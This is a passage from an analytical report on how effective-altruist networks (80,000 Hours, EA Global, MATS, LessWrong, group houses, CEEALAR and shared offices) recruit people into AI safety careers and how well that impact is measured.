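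The board's manager replied that it endorsed roles, not organisations. The manager argued that even a reckless company needs someone to stop its models from being stolen, and that the world is safer if that person is good at it. The manager also trusted the safety teams' published aims enough to keep listing them, but would reconsider if a team published no relevant research for about a year or its stated goal shifted away from safety. One supporter of the listings added that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, probably with people who cared less about the risks.

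80,000 Hours kept the OpenAI listings but rewrote their notes to warn more plainly about the company and to avoid implying approval of its other jobs. This answered the complaint about endorsement better than the one about judgement, since the job board still had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of its teams' work. The critics' point that candidates do not need the advertisement is persuasive for alignment researchers, but it also suggests that the listings do little harm, because few researchers would decide differently without them. The point is weaker for security specialists, who might never have thought of an AI company as a place to reduce risk.

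### The 2025 decision to focus on advanced AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it continued to produce material on pandemics, nuclear war, animal farming and much else. In early 2025 it decided to focus nearly all its new work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its stated reasons were that AGI by 2030 was plausible, that few people were working on the risks, and that laws and norms were still open to influence.

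The change affected advising less than the website and podcast, which had covered a wider range of subjects. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. Older articles on other subjects stayed online, but new ones had to help AI go better in some way.

Some effective altruists objected that a broad careers service with a reputation built over thirteen years would be very hard to replace, and wanted the AI work to have a separate name. Staff replied that they had considered a second website but still had to decide what to do with their existing staff and site. They acknowledged that people who arrive looking for advice on global poverty, and who might gradually have become interested in AI, may now leave at the first page, so a narrower focus could even reduce the number of people who end up working on AI. But a plainer message might reach people who care about AI and have no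 interest in EA.

The advising team also began to approach people who could contribute to AI safety soon and offer them calls. This matters more for established researchers switching fields than anything else the organisation has done, because they no longer have to find 80,000 Hours, absorb its ideas and fill in a form. The team now focuses on people who could make a large difference soon, which often means people with at least five years of work experience. 80,000 Hours has not published how many people it approached, how many accepted, or how many of those changed jobs.

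### Counting plan changes

For years, 80,000 Hours tried to measure its effect on careers directly. It recorded a "plan change" when someone moved to a path it considered more valuable, at least partly because of its help. Under the system it used in 2018, staff rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They based the rating on how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much more good the new career would do than the one the person would otherwise have had. These two factors are close to *p* and *r* − *a* in the multiplier argument.

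By the end of 2018 the organisation had recorded 1,986 changes rated 1, 133 rated 10, 20 rated 100 and one rated 1,000. The ratings add up to about 6,000 points, roughly half of which came from 21 people. 80,000 Hours calculated that it had spent $45,000 and a little under half a year of staff time for every 100 points. The donors and researchers it consulted typically valued a change rated 100 at $1 million to $3 million, though it warned that their method might exaggerate the value.

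Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then asked some of the people whose career changes had been rated highest for more detail on what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Several gave it a much smaller role than the review had. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on these changes by a factor of two, and when staff rechecked their own cases, five of the top-rated changes no longer met the standard. 80,000 Hours admits in *Our mistakes* to having been "overly credulous" about how easily it could change a career. The problem was worst with people who already had ties to EA, since someone else in the movement might well have helped them make the same move. When advice had only brought a move forward, staff had also failed to allow properly for what the person would have learned by staying longer in their old job.

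At those prices, the recruiting would still be a very good bargain with half the benefit. But the prices came from people inside the movement, so anyone who doubts the value of the work can't use the calculation to judge whether the recruiting was worth it.

80,000 Hours replaced the points with two measures. One was a small number of "top plan changes", which staff investigated in depth. The other counted people who took a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours reported 11 net new top changes and 188 of the broader kind in its November 2020 review. In a 2022 user survey, 266 people met the broader standard, and staff considered 19 of those cases the most impressive. The 30% threshold is low, because if everyone counted were exactly at it, and right about their own chances, 70 in every 100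 would have made the change anyway.

Since then, the public record has become less detailed. The review of 2023 to mid-2025 lists calls, placements and a few individual stories, but no total for plan changes. 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* says that shorter updates every six months have replaced the old in-depth reports.

All these methods rely on asking people what would have happened to them otherwise. 80,000 Hours could instead observe this in a comparison group. It could compare applicants just above and just below the line for acceptance or, more fairly still, draw lots among borderline applicants. Comparing advisees with everyone it turned away would not work, because the team chose advisees for their promise. 80,000 Hours receives over 9,000 applications a year and already uses software to sort them, so there should be enough people near the line. If 30 of every 100 borderline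 applicants who got a call were working in AI safety two years later, compared with 25 of every 100 who did not get one, advising would have added five careers per 100 calls, rather than 30. The 2026 advertisement for advisers lists finding out "whether advising is working" as a project a new recruit might take on.

### Machine learning researchers in the records

80,000 Hours' reviews don't include a count of machine learning researchers among its applicants, its advisees or the people whose plans it changed. Descriptions of the earlier years suggest that these were mostly people early in their careers. In 2018 the organisation aimed its work especially at graduates between 20 and 35. Its example of a typical strong applicant had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read its articles on AI safety, and wanted help getting into a relevant graduate programme.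 It also advised two tenured professors that year, but the review doesn't include their subjects.

80,000 Hours made a similar mistake when it advised people in 2017 about becoming AI safety researchers. Staff later learned that some leading figures in the field set a higher bar than the advice had assumed, expecting candidates to be good enough for one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. Most of the people affected were by then graduate students in machine learning. 80,000 Hours took comfort that they had good alternatives, such as machine learning engineering and earning to give. Some of the people it had steered towards machine learning for the sake of safety might therefore end up in ordinary industry jobs.

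The newer emphasis on experience could bring in more career switchers, but they won't necessarily come from machine learning. 80,000 Hours tells established professionals that they don't need a background in AI, and that the experienced people employers find hardest to hire are often in policy, law, operations and management.

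## EA Global, workshops and training programmes

EA Global, the movement's main conference series, provides much of the in-person contact that usually precedes a large career change. Smaller workshops, bootcamps and mentoring programmes try to teach people who worry about AI how to do alignment research.

### How EA Global works

Applicants fill in a form, which CEA's staff assess. CEA's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* describes the intended audience as people who have a solid understanding of EA's core ideas and have already acted on them, for instance by choosing a degree or applying for jobs because of them. CEA sometimes admits people who are less invested in EA but whose profession would make them useful to other attendees. A machine learning researcher with no history in EA could be admitted on that basis, though mainly as someone for the others to consult. EAGx conferences, which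 local organisers run with CEA's money and support, admit people who know the core ideas and are still working out how to act on them.

Enthusiasm for effective altruism does not guarantee admission to EA Global. *My personal story of rejection from EA Global* was written by someone who had tried to live by EA principles since 2010, was repeatedly turned down, and felt pushed out of the community as a result.

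A week or two before the conference, attendees get access to an app called Swapcard, where they write a profile saying what they do and what help they can offer. They can look through other profiles and ask people to meet at a particular time and place. Some attendees skip most of the talks and have one meeting after another. The app also has a jobs board, and organisations that are hiring take stands at a careers fair. A ticket normally costs $500, but students and job-seekers can ask for a free one, and some attendees get help with travel.

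The largest conference so far, by CEA's count, was in London in June 2025, with 1,596 attendees and a net cost of around $850 per attendee. EA Global's organisers thought it likely that more than 10,000 meetings took place, or about a dozen per person over a weekend if each meeting involved two people. Without the conference, a student who wanted advice from a dozen people in AI safety would have to write to each of them, and many wouldn't reply.

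Not everyone at EA Global is looking for a career. MIT FutureTech (2026) reports that eight members of an MIT research group went to the London conference in May 2026 and met staff from Longview Philanthropy, the World Bank and the UK government's AI safety institute, among others.

### What CEA's figures measure

Attendance rose at all of CEA's main kinds of event in 2025. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, give these counts of individual attendees:

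| Type of event | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 |
| EAGx and similar | 2,866 | 3,238 |
| EA Summits (introductory events) | 409 | 1,095 |
| Virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 |

Li and colleagues credit much of EA Global's growth to moving the American east coast conference to New York and sending more emails. They say CEA did not lower its admission standard. For 2026 they set a more modest target of 10 to 15% growth across CEA's programmes. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, cited attendance at the New York conference that October as a sign that the movement was recovering, but gave no figure.

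CEA also asks attendees what they gained from the conference, just afterwards and again about six months later. CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) reports over 155,000 "meaningful connections" among more than 18,000 attendees since 2018, or between eight and nine each. Attendees rated the conference five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. These figures are self-reported by people who chose to attend and mostly enjoyed it, and a connection may be only a pleasant half-hour conversation.

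The same anniversary article includes staff members' accounts of how EA Global changed their lives. Angelina Li volunteered at the Boston conference in 2017, and the director of events noted her name and recruited her five years later. Hers is a believable example of one weekend changing a career, but that career was in running conferences, as were several others in the article.

CEA's newer measure relies less on people's own opinions. Staff use LinkedIn to count people who hold what CEA considers a high-impact job and who took part in one of its programmes in the previous three years. Clicking a single link in the EA newsletter counts as taking part. The total rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025. About 30% of the increase came from people who already had such a job when they first encountered CEA. Li and colleagues say they are not claiming that CEA caused these careers.

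In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 48% of respondents asked to pick the most influential of CEA's programmes chose EA Global, nearly twice as many as chose the EA Forum. The samples were small. When the question covered all EA organisations, only 7% named CEA as the greatest influence on their careers and 61% named 80,000 Hours, as one would expect in a survey of its own users.

### Workshops and bootcamps for technical people

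From 2018, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that teaches techniques for clearer thinking, ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. They invited programmers, mathematicians and computer science students, housed and fed them for about four days, and mixed exercises in reasoning with discussion of AI risk and how research might reduce it. MIRI hoped to hire some of the participants and did, although at least one participant published a critical account of the experience. The workshops are the clearest case of the networks inviting people for their technical skill and then trying to interest them in alignment, but nobody seems to have published figures on what the participants MIRI didn't hire went on to do.

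Redwood Research, an alignment organisation in Berkeley, instead taught machine learning to people who already cared about alignment. In 2022 it ran MLAB, a bootcamp for people who could program well but had little experience of machine learning. For about three weeks, they worked in pairs, building the parts of modern AI systems from scratch. A later bootcamp, REMIX, taught mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. One REMIX student went on to an internship at Redwood, ran Harvard's AI safety group and later joined OpenAI.

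In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, seven of the 329 respondents named MLAB or REMIX among the top four influences on their careers, while 66 named 80,000 Hours. The bootcamps probably influenced a much larger share of the people they reached, since each took only a few dozen participants, whereas 80,000 Hours gave more than 2,500 advising calls between 2020 and 2022 and also had a large website. However, the funder knew Berkeley well and may have been more likely to survey people who had been there.

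Several shorter workshops in the Bay Area in 2022 involved less teaching, and much of their value came from meeting the other attendees. Icecone, in Berkeley, focused on AI risk and drew people who had been organising student groups. Ryan Kidd, who now helps lead MATS, met Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and many future colleagues there. Aric Floyd, who now makes videos for 80,000 Hours, left persuaded that AI safety was very important but less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to achieve it. Max Nadeau had planned to spend three days in the area, but stayed for six weeks after meeting someone from Redwood at a smaller retreat called Impact Generator, who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at its bootcamp.

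### MATS

MATS began as a side project of full-time students at Stanford and has become the best-documented of these programmes. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, who supervise them on a project for about ten weeks. In the winter of 2023–24, according to MATS, 63 scholars worked with 20 mentors and received a stipend of $30 an hour. Of the scholars, 48% were still studying for a degree and only 10% had a doctorate. Most therefore had no research career to leave, though the doctoral students among them may have switched from other research.

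MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Language models removed applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest. In the experimental research track, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS reduced the research part by 15% if the applicant's experience was in a neighbouring area to the projects they wanted to join, and by 40% if it was in a distant one. About 600 applicants reached the final stage, in which mentors ranked the people who had applied to work with them.

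The reduction disadvantages a physicist more than someone from machine learning. It also means that an undergraduate with a modest amount of alignment research can outscore an accomplished scientist with none. People from neighbouring areas do get in. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, for example, is a first-person account by an applicant who had studied mathematics and computer science, done research on automated planning, and was about to start a master's degree in machine learning. Eight of the nine groups of mentors this applicant applied to said no.

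MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 replied (46%). Of these, 49% were employed or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since the programme, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews.

### Does meeting people change careers?

Bergal, at Coefficient Giving, suggests that many people think about AI safety in a detached way when they only read about it online, and start to see a career change as a real possibility once they spend time with others at the same stage. Bergal is speculating from anecdotes, several of them from the 2022 workshops.

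Those anecdotes fit at least as well with the view that workshops connect people who already think AI safety matters to others in the field. Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming and that it was important for it to go well, but hadn't known that anyone worked on the problem. Before Icecone, Kidd had helped run an EA group, completed a course on AI safety and taken part in the MATS pilot. The workshops gave both of them introductions and, in Nadeau's case, a job offer. Floyd is a better example of someone who changed his mind at an event.

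In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, the most common reason they gave for finding the programme useful was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). None of the categories was a change of mind about what to work on, and people who had applied to an alignment programme had mostly made that decision already. MATS warns that the survey over-represents its more successful and engaged alumni.

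#### A before-and-after study

The most careful public attempt to measure the effects of a conference found almost none. James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, of the organising committee for EAGxAustralia 2023, surveyed attendees shortly before the conference and again six months later. They put the same questions to people who didn't attend but were on the EA mailing list or had other contact with EA. The questions did not mention the conference, and covered topics such as how many friends in EA a person had, how high a priority they thought AI risk should be, and when they had last applied to work at an EA organisation.

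On 20 numerical measures, attendees changed no more than non-attendees, except that non-attendees' reported donations fell sharply. Fodor and Tidmarsh attribute this fall to a few large donors who give once a year, before the Australian tax year ends in June. On most measures they could rule out an effect larger than about 20%. The result counts equally against the ideas that a conference makes most people noticeably more committed and that commitment fades without one.

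*Case control survey of EAGx attendees* is weak evidence against the idea that a conference changes a few careers. Only 38 attendees and 40 others completed both surveys. One reader calculated in the comments that a sample of this size had only a 22.8% chance of detecting a true difference of around 0.2 points on the study's scales. A reliable answer would have required about 200 people in each group. If one attendee in ten moved two points up a scale and the other nine stayed where they were, the average would rise by 0.2 points, and the study would probably have missed it. The two groups also differed from the start. Attendees had more EA friends and were already applying for more EA jobs, probably because more of them were students.

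#### What rejected applicants could show

Asking participants what they would otherwise have done gives a rough idea of how much a programme adds. Of the MATS scholars in the winter of 2023–24, 24% said they might have done alignment research on their own, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment, though they could choose more than one answer. The second group is a much clearer gain for the field than the first.

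BlueDot Impact has estimated how many people its 2022 alignment course brought into AI safety. Of the people who took the course, 123 were working roughly full-time in the field by 2024, compared with 18 when it began. BlueDot compared their survey answers with the career plans they had written in 2022, and estimated that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have been in the field without the course and the other 85 would have entered anyway. It believes the course helped those 85 get there sooner. The written plans make the estimate more reliable than one based on memory alone, but BlueDot was assessing its own course.

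As with 80,000 Hours' advising calls, a comparison with similar people who didn't get in would be better. MATS is well placed to make one because its mentors already rank their applicants. For each group of mentors, it could follow the last person to receive an offer and the first person on the waiting list who never got one. These two people should be nearly equal in ability and interest, so if many more of those who received offers were working in alignment two years later, most of the difference would be due to the programme. Comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off for the final stage would work less well. Only about a fifth of those who reached that stage got an offer, and presumably fewer of those who only just reached it, so even a large effect of MATS would barely change the group's average.

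Some rejected applicants will later join MATS or find a place on another programme, which would complicate the comparison. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants had applied before. The planning researcher whom MATS accepted had also applied to two other fellowships, Astra and OpenAI's. The comparison would therefore show how much better MATS is than an applicant's next-best option. A funder deciding whether to enlarge MATS needs to know that, but it would understate what all the programmes achieve together. A participant in the online discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* proposed following the alumni of several programmes over time. This would help to show which programme does most, but it would still leave out people who joined none of them.

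CEA could do something similar with the EA Global applicants it finds hardest to decide about. One commenter on the Australian study, who was involved in measuring the impact of such events, said the study had made them more inclined to try following people over time.

### The objection that recruiting feeds capabilities work

Alignment and capabilities work need the same skills, so any programme that trains people for alignment will also train some for capabilities work. People discussing MATS online also worried that it attracts applicants who mainly want a prestigious industry job.

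One defence of MATS compares the number of capabilities researchers with the number of safety researchers. Suppose there are 10,000 in capabilities and 1,000 in safety, and MATS trains 1,000 more people, half of whom go into each field. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The person who proposed these numbers made them up for illustration and thought it very pessimistic to guess that half would go into capabilities.

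It isn't obvious that the ratio is what matters, but there is a simple model in which it does. Let *K* be the amount of capabilities work that remains before AI becomes dangerous, *C* the number of capabilities researchers and *S* the number of safety researchers, and suppose each of them does one unit of work a year. Dangerous AI arrives after *K* ÷ *C* years. By then, the safety researchers have done

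*S* × *K* ÷ *C*

units of work. Since *K* is fixed, the total depends only on the ratio of *S* to *C*. In the example it rises from *K* ÷ 10 to *K* ÷ 7, an increase of 43%, even though the danger arrives about 5% sooner.

Under the model, starting from 10:1, training helps as long as fewer than ten people go into capabilities for each one who goes into safety, so a programme that lost nine-tenths of its graduates to capabilities work would still do some good. Readers who find this implausible have reason to doubt one of the model's assumptions. It assumes that every recruit is average and that safety work can be done before the dangerous systems exist to be studied. It also gives no value to time itself, although 5% less of it is a real loss to those who, like MIRI, expect more from laws and public persuasion than from research.

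The model also relies on the assumption that safety work doesn't speed up capabilities. A critic of MATS in the same discussion disputed this, arguing that research that makes today's systems more reliable also makes them more useful and easier to sell, and may do little to control systems much more capable than people. If the critic is right, some of the people in *S* belong in *C*, and nobody can tell which ones from their job titles. The person who put forward the ratio argument had said that capabilities researchers who have been through a safety programme might misuse what they learned, but might also be more willing to move into safety when new evidence appears. This person thought the benefit was probably larger.

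#### MATS's own figures

MATS figures on how many alumni go into capabilities work vary. In the 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) described their work as capabilities, while about 56 described theirs as alignment. A member of the MATS team has since given a much lower ratio from longer-term career data, with about eight alumni employed in safety for each one in capabilities.

Non-response could explain the whole gap. About 85 alumni didn't answer the survey, and someone who had left for a capabilities job had less reason to respond. If half of the non-respondents were working in safety and one in seven in capabilities, the ratio for all alumni would be between 7:1 and 8:1. Respondents also classified their own jobs, and two people doing the same job at an AI company might disagree about whether it counts as safety. The 8:1 ratio is safer to use, though the data behind it are less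 open to inspection than the survey.

Under the model, training is still far from doing harm at 8:1. One safety recruit offsets ten average capabilities recruits, so eight offset 80, and the ninth person would have to do as much for capabilities as 80 average researchers to cancel them out. The same member of the MATS team thinks the break-even point is probably closer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though ten "isn't crazy". A figure of 100 assumes that safety researchers are much more valuable than the headcounts alone imply. At either figure, 8:1 looks favourable unless the rare person who goes into capabilities work is exceptional.

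#### The founding of the AI companies

The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference organised by MIRI's predecessor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to MIRI, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a notable figure in EA's early days, although he now keeps his distance from it. According to eNCA, GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to these companies.

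A critic of Bergal's article wrote that if the three companies count as results of capacity building, then capacity building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, answered that anyone who counts the harms that broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The same networks produced most of the early work on AI risk, and their public record of worrying about it for years gives them some authority now that governments are asking what to do. Habryka still thought it quite plausible that the net effect was negative. Bergal was more confident that the networks had done more good than harm. Without them, Bergal argued, powerful AI would have come somewhat later, but people would have thought much less about the danger, and the extra time would not have made up for that.

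Nobody can check either view, because both depend on how soon someone else would have built such companies. Google and others were already investing heavily in machine learning, which suggests the delay would have been a few years at most. But a few years could matter a great deal if people used them well, and Bergal's reply assumes they wouldn't have.

The objection applies less to recruiting today. AI companies now have far more money and many more applicants than the networks could supply, so a few extra capabilities researchers from MATS barely speed them up. Habryka still objects to where recruiters send people. He expects programmes to do harm when they steer people into jobs that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal influence, and good when the jobs reward helping others understand the situation accurately. By that test, an alumnus on a safety team at a leading AI company,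 whom MATS would count among the eight, might belong on the other side of the ratio.

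## LessWrong, group houses and shared offices

Anyone can read LessWrong, and a person who rents a room in a house with safety researchers may hear about the field for years. Conferences and bootcamps, by contrast, select their applicants and last between a weekend and a few weeks.

### Reading and writing on LessWrong

People can read LessWrong without an account and follow an argument for months without anyone knowing. Few respondents in the 2023 survey named the site itself as a top influence, though more named Yudkowsky's writing, much of which is posted there.

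In 2017, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Habryka runs, learning about alignment from public material was nearly impossible or took more than 200 hours. The ideas spread mainly through conversations with a few researchers, chiefly around MIRI and Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI. By 2020, Lightcone estimates, many people could learn enough by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best LessWrong posts. These figures come from a fundraising appeal and look like guesses, but it is easy to believe that learning became faster. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who wrote some of the introductory essays, judged in 2020 that the site's more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". The change probably matters most to people who already have careers. A machine learning researcher with a full-time job might spend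 25 hours looking into an odd argument, but few would spend five working weeks on it or move to Berkeley to have someone explain it.

Transformer reports that many alignment researchers gather on LessWrong and that some publish there before anywhere else. A student who posts an objection in the comments under an essay may therefore get a reply from the person who wrote it, without needing an introduction or a conference ticket.

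Some commenters later write their own posts. A post gives strangers a sample of the writer's work, along with other readers' votes and criticisms, and it stays online. Posts and comments can help a writer get hired, because employers in a small field like to hire people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" with someone he already knows, whereas he has to vet "a random person from the internet". Someone who has written good comments under his posts for a year is already somewhat familiar to him.

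Posts may now be losing some of their value as work samples. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in previous years, and that chatbots seem to send it hundreds or thousands of people a day. New submissions more than tripled, and many broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Moderators must approve a newcomer's first post while sorting through many low-quality ones.

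Lightcone also says that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Even if that is right, it is poor evidence that the site brings people into alignment, because these leaders build powerful AI.

### How Alignment Forum membership works

The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018, after a few months of testing. The team said at the time that it wanted a single place for researchers to talk and a better introduction for people getting involved. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where it makes up a small part of the content.

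The AI Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members, according to its page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which the team updated in 2021. Members can post and comment without review and can promote other people's writing from LessWrong to the Forum. The team is likely to offer membership only once several existing members are excited about a person's work. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

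Someone with no connections would normally start by posting on LessWrong. A member or administrator who likes a post can promote it to the AI Alignment Forum, and the writer can then join the discussion of it there. A writer whose contributions are repeatedly promoted may eventually be invited to join. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly to the Forum, which promises a decision within three days. Meanwhile, anyone can read and discuss the submission on LessWrong. Several hundred researchers had contributed to the Forum by 2021, so most contributors can't have been members.

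In practice, membership has depended a good deal on being known. One academic applied three times and got an answer only after a friend asked. A moderator apologised and said the application form was never meant to produce individual replies. The team consulted the forms when deciding whom to invite, but it invited almost nobody without a long record of alignment work that it thought was good. The moderator defended the high bar by saying that nearly all the researchers the team had consulted before the launch said they wouldn't take part in an open forum. Another moderator described going through a backlog of old applications and approving three or four people. According to that moderator, people usually became members by writing comments that earned promotion, already being known for alignment work, or attending an event whose participants the team thought should be members.

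The academic had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the Forum, and expected that having to go through a site about rationality would put other researchers off. This makes it harder for switchers to gain recognition. They have spent years learning to write conference papers, and although the moderators take papers into account, the recommended route rewards people who enjoy LessWrong. Switchers can still read everything on the Forum and apply for alignment jobs without being members.

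Newcomers have also had trouble knowing where to start. The AI Alignment Forum recommended four series of essays by researchers at MIRI, DeepMind and elsewhere. One reader who became interested in late 2021 started with the first on the list, *Embedded Agency*, a theoretical MIRI series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. The reader found it a confusing introduction, though they later came to appreciate it, and didn't realise at first that there was other important reading beyond the four series. Another commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, which many machine learning researchers would have found more familiar.

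### Group houses

A group house usually starts when one or two people sign a lease and fill the other rooms with friends and friends of friends. Time magazine described one in a Victorian building in San Francisco, where effective altruists, AI researchers, rationalists and startup founders shared the high rent. About a third of the residents considered themselves effective altruists. The house regularly hosted effective altruist events but had no formal tie to the movement.

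The newsletter Noahpinion describes a wider group of young people around San Francisco's AI industry who also often live in group houses, many of them in a district that a technology investor's employee nicknamed "Cerebral Valley". A safety researcher may therefore live with someone whose startup depends on more powerful models, and either could persuade the other.

Living together makes a career change easier. Lower rent lets a person leave a job before finding the next one. Housemates hear about vacancies before anyone advertises them, and can introduce a newcomer to the person who is hiring. An engineer who doubts the case for AI risk can discuss the same doubt with housemates many times, and will either get better answers than an essay would give or find that nobody in the house has a good one.

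Group houses are the least well measured route into the field. They have no application forms, attendance lists or alumni surveys, and nobody seems to have counted the houses, their residents, or the residents who took up alignment after moving in. The 2020 survey's figure for people who first heard of EA from someone they knew doesn't separate housemates from schoolfriends. Most people presumably get a room because they already know someone in the house, and many will be interested in the subjects discussed there before they arrive. Even if half the residents of a house work on alignment, it's therefore unclear how many, if any, do so because they lived there.

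### The residence in Blackpool

One residence, first called the EA Hotel, does select its residents and publish figures. Greg Colbourn, who had made money from cryptocurrency, bought a hotel in the English seaside resort of Blackpool at the end of 2017. According to the project, hotels there are some of the cheapest property in the developed world, because tourists had started to go abroad and many hotels lacked permission to be turned into homes. The hotel gave free room and board to people doing independent work that effective altruists considered valuable.

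It is now the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, or CEEALAR, and houses 15 to 20 people at a time. Residents pay between nothing and £900 a month for a room and vegan meals, depending on their means. They can stay for up to six weeks at first, then extend their stay to up to a year.

CEEALAR houses both machine learning practitioners moving into safety and people learning machine learning to work on safety. Its examples of residents include a machine learning engineer retraining for safety research and a mathematics graduate with an independent alignment project. CEEALAR's *Our Alumni* lists someone who was learning machine learning to work on alignment. Others came to explore careers, or to work on mental health or animal charities. No published figures divide the residents by background.

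Staff treat the first weeks as a trial. They live and work alongside the residents, so they can see how someone thinks, works with others and copes with a setback before agreeing to a longer stay. A funder reading an application sees much less, which is the main argument for supporting talented people there who have no track record.

*CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025) reports that the residence had supported 66 people so far that year, 36% more than the year before. It has about 20 places, so the average stay would be roughly three months if the building was always full. Residents said they were 106% more productive than they would have been elsewhere, and 89% found CEEALAR more impactful than EA Global. They were answering questions from the organisation that gave them cheap housing, which may have biased their answers, and being more productive does not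 necessarily bring someone closer to a job in alignment.

One former resident of CEEALAR in Blackpool used to edit videos for online business courses they considered toxic, and now hosts what they call the largest French-language podcast on AI safety. The organisers of a British version of ML4Good, a machine learning bootcamp, met at the residence and ran the bootcamp with CEEALAR's support. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, with a grant to run 18 bootcamps in 18 months. If any of its students become alignment researchers, CEEALAR will have played a small part in their recruitment.

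CEEALAR planned to start following up with former residents in 2026, at 6, 12 and 24 months after they leave. When it made this plan, it had enough money for about four months, and its nineteenth-century roof was in danger of collapse.

### Shared offices

Shared offices offer much of the same contact as group houses without requiring people to live together. The organisation running an office decides who gets a desk, so the people working there have usually passed some sort of selection. Constellation's office in Berkeley is one of the best known.

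Lighthaven, also in Berkeley, is partly an office and partly a conference centre. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025) describes it as a former hotel with five buildings and calls it the rationalists' de facto headquarters. Lightcone Infrastructure owns the site and hosts researchers, training programmes and writing residencies there. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* counts more than 35 programmes and large events there in a year, with many thousands of attendees.

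Those events cover most of the campus's costs. In 2025 it cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and clients paid $3.2 million, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Donors covered the rest. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone nearly $3 million over two years, mostly for LessWrong, but $370,000 of it was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Lightcone says that political and institutional constraints now stop most large funders from supporting it. In late 2025 it warned that it would probably shut down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million.

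The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) hosts researchers and several training programmes, including the nine-week Pivotal Research Fellowship. Fellows with strong projects can keep their funding, mentor and workspace for up to six more months (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). Pivotal Research reports that 70% of those who applied for an extension in one recent cohort received funding. The extra months matter because a nine-week project seldom leads straight to a job, and fellows who stay at LISA work near people who know which teams are about to hire.

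Some student groups have copied the model on a smaller scale. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub gives members priority for its office space. According to its *Membership Application*, they also read papers with visiting researchers and can meet past members who now work at DeepMind, Redwood and the British government's AI safety institute. For an undergraduate, this may be the first time alignment looks like an ordinary job.

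Offices are easier to study than houses because the operators know who had a desk and when. But most people at LISA or Constellation are already in a training programme or employed in the field, so offices probably do more to keep people in alignment and help them move between jobs than to interest them in the field.

### Karnofsky's house and the OpenAI grant

The best-documented shared house in the field appears in the records of a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. Under the agreement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

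Open Philanthropy reported in the announcement's "Relationship disclosures" section that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Both were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was by then engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Elsewhere in the announcement, Open Philanthropy also presented these ties as an advantage, saying that "informal relationships" between the two staffs would help them communicate. It said it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in judging OpenAI and DeepMind the two most suitable organisations to work with. It did not say whether those advisers included Amodei and Christiano, who worked for OpenAI.

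Benjamin Hoffman, a critic of the grant, described it in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* as buying Karnofsky a seat on the board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, so the two sides roughly agreed on the grant's purpose but disagreed about whether it would make AI safer. Hoffman feared that OpenAI would draw attention and funding away from groups such as MIRI.

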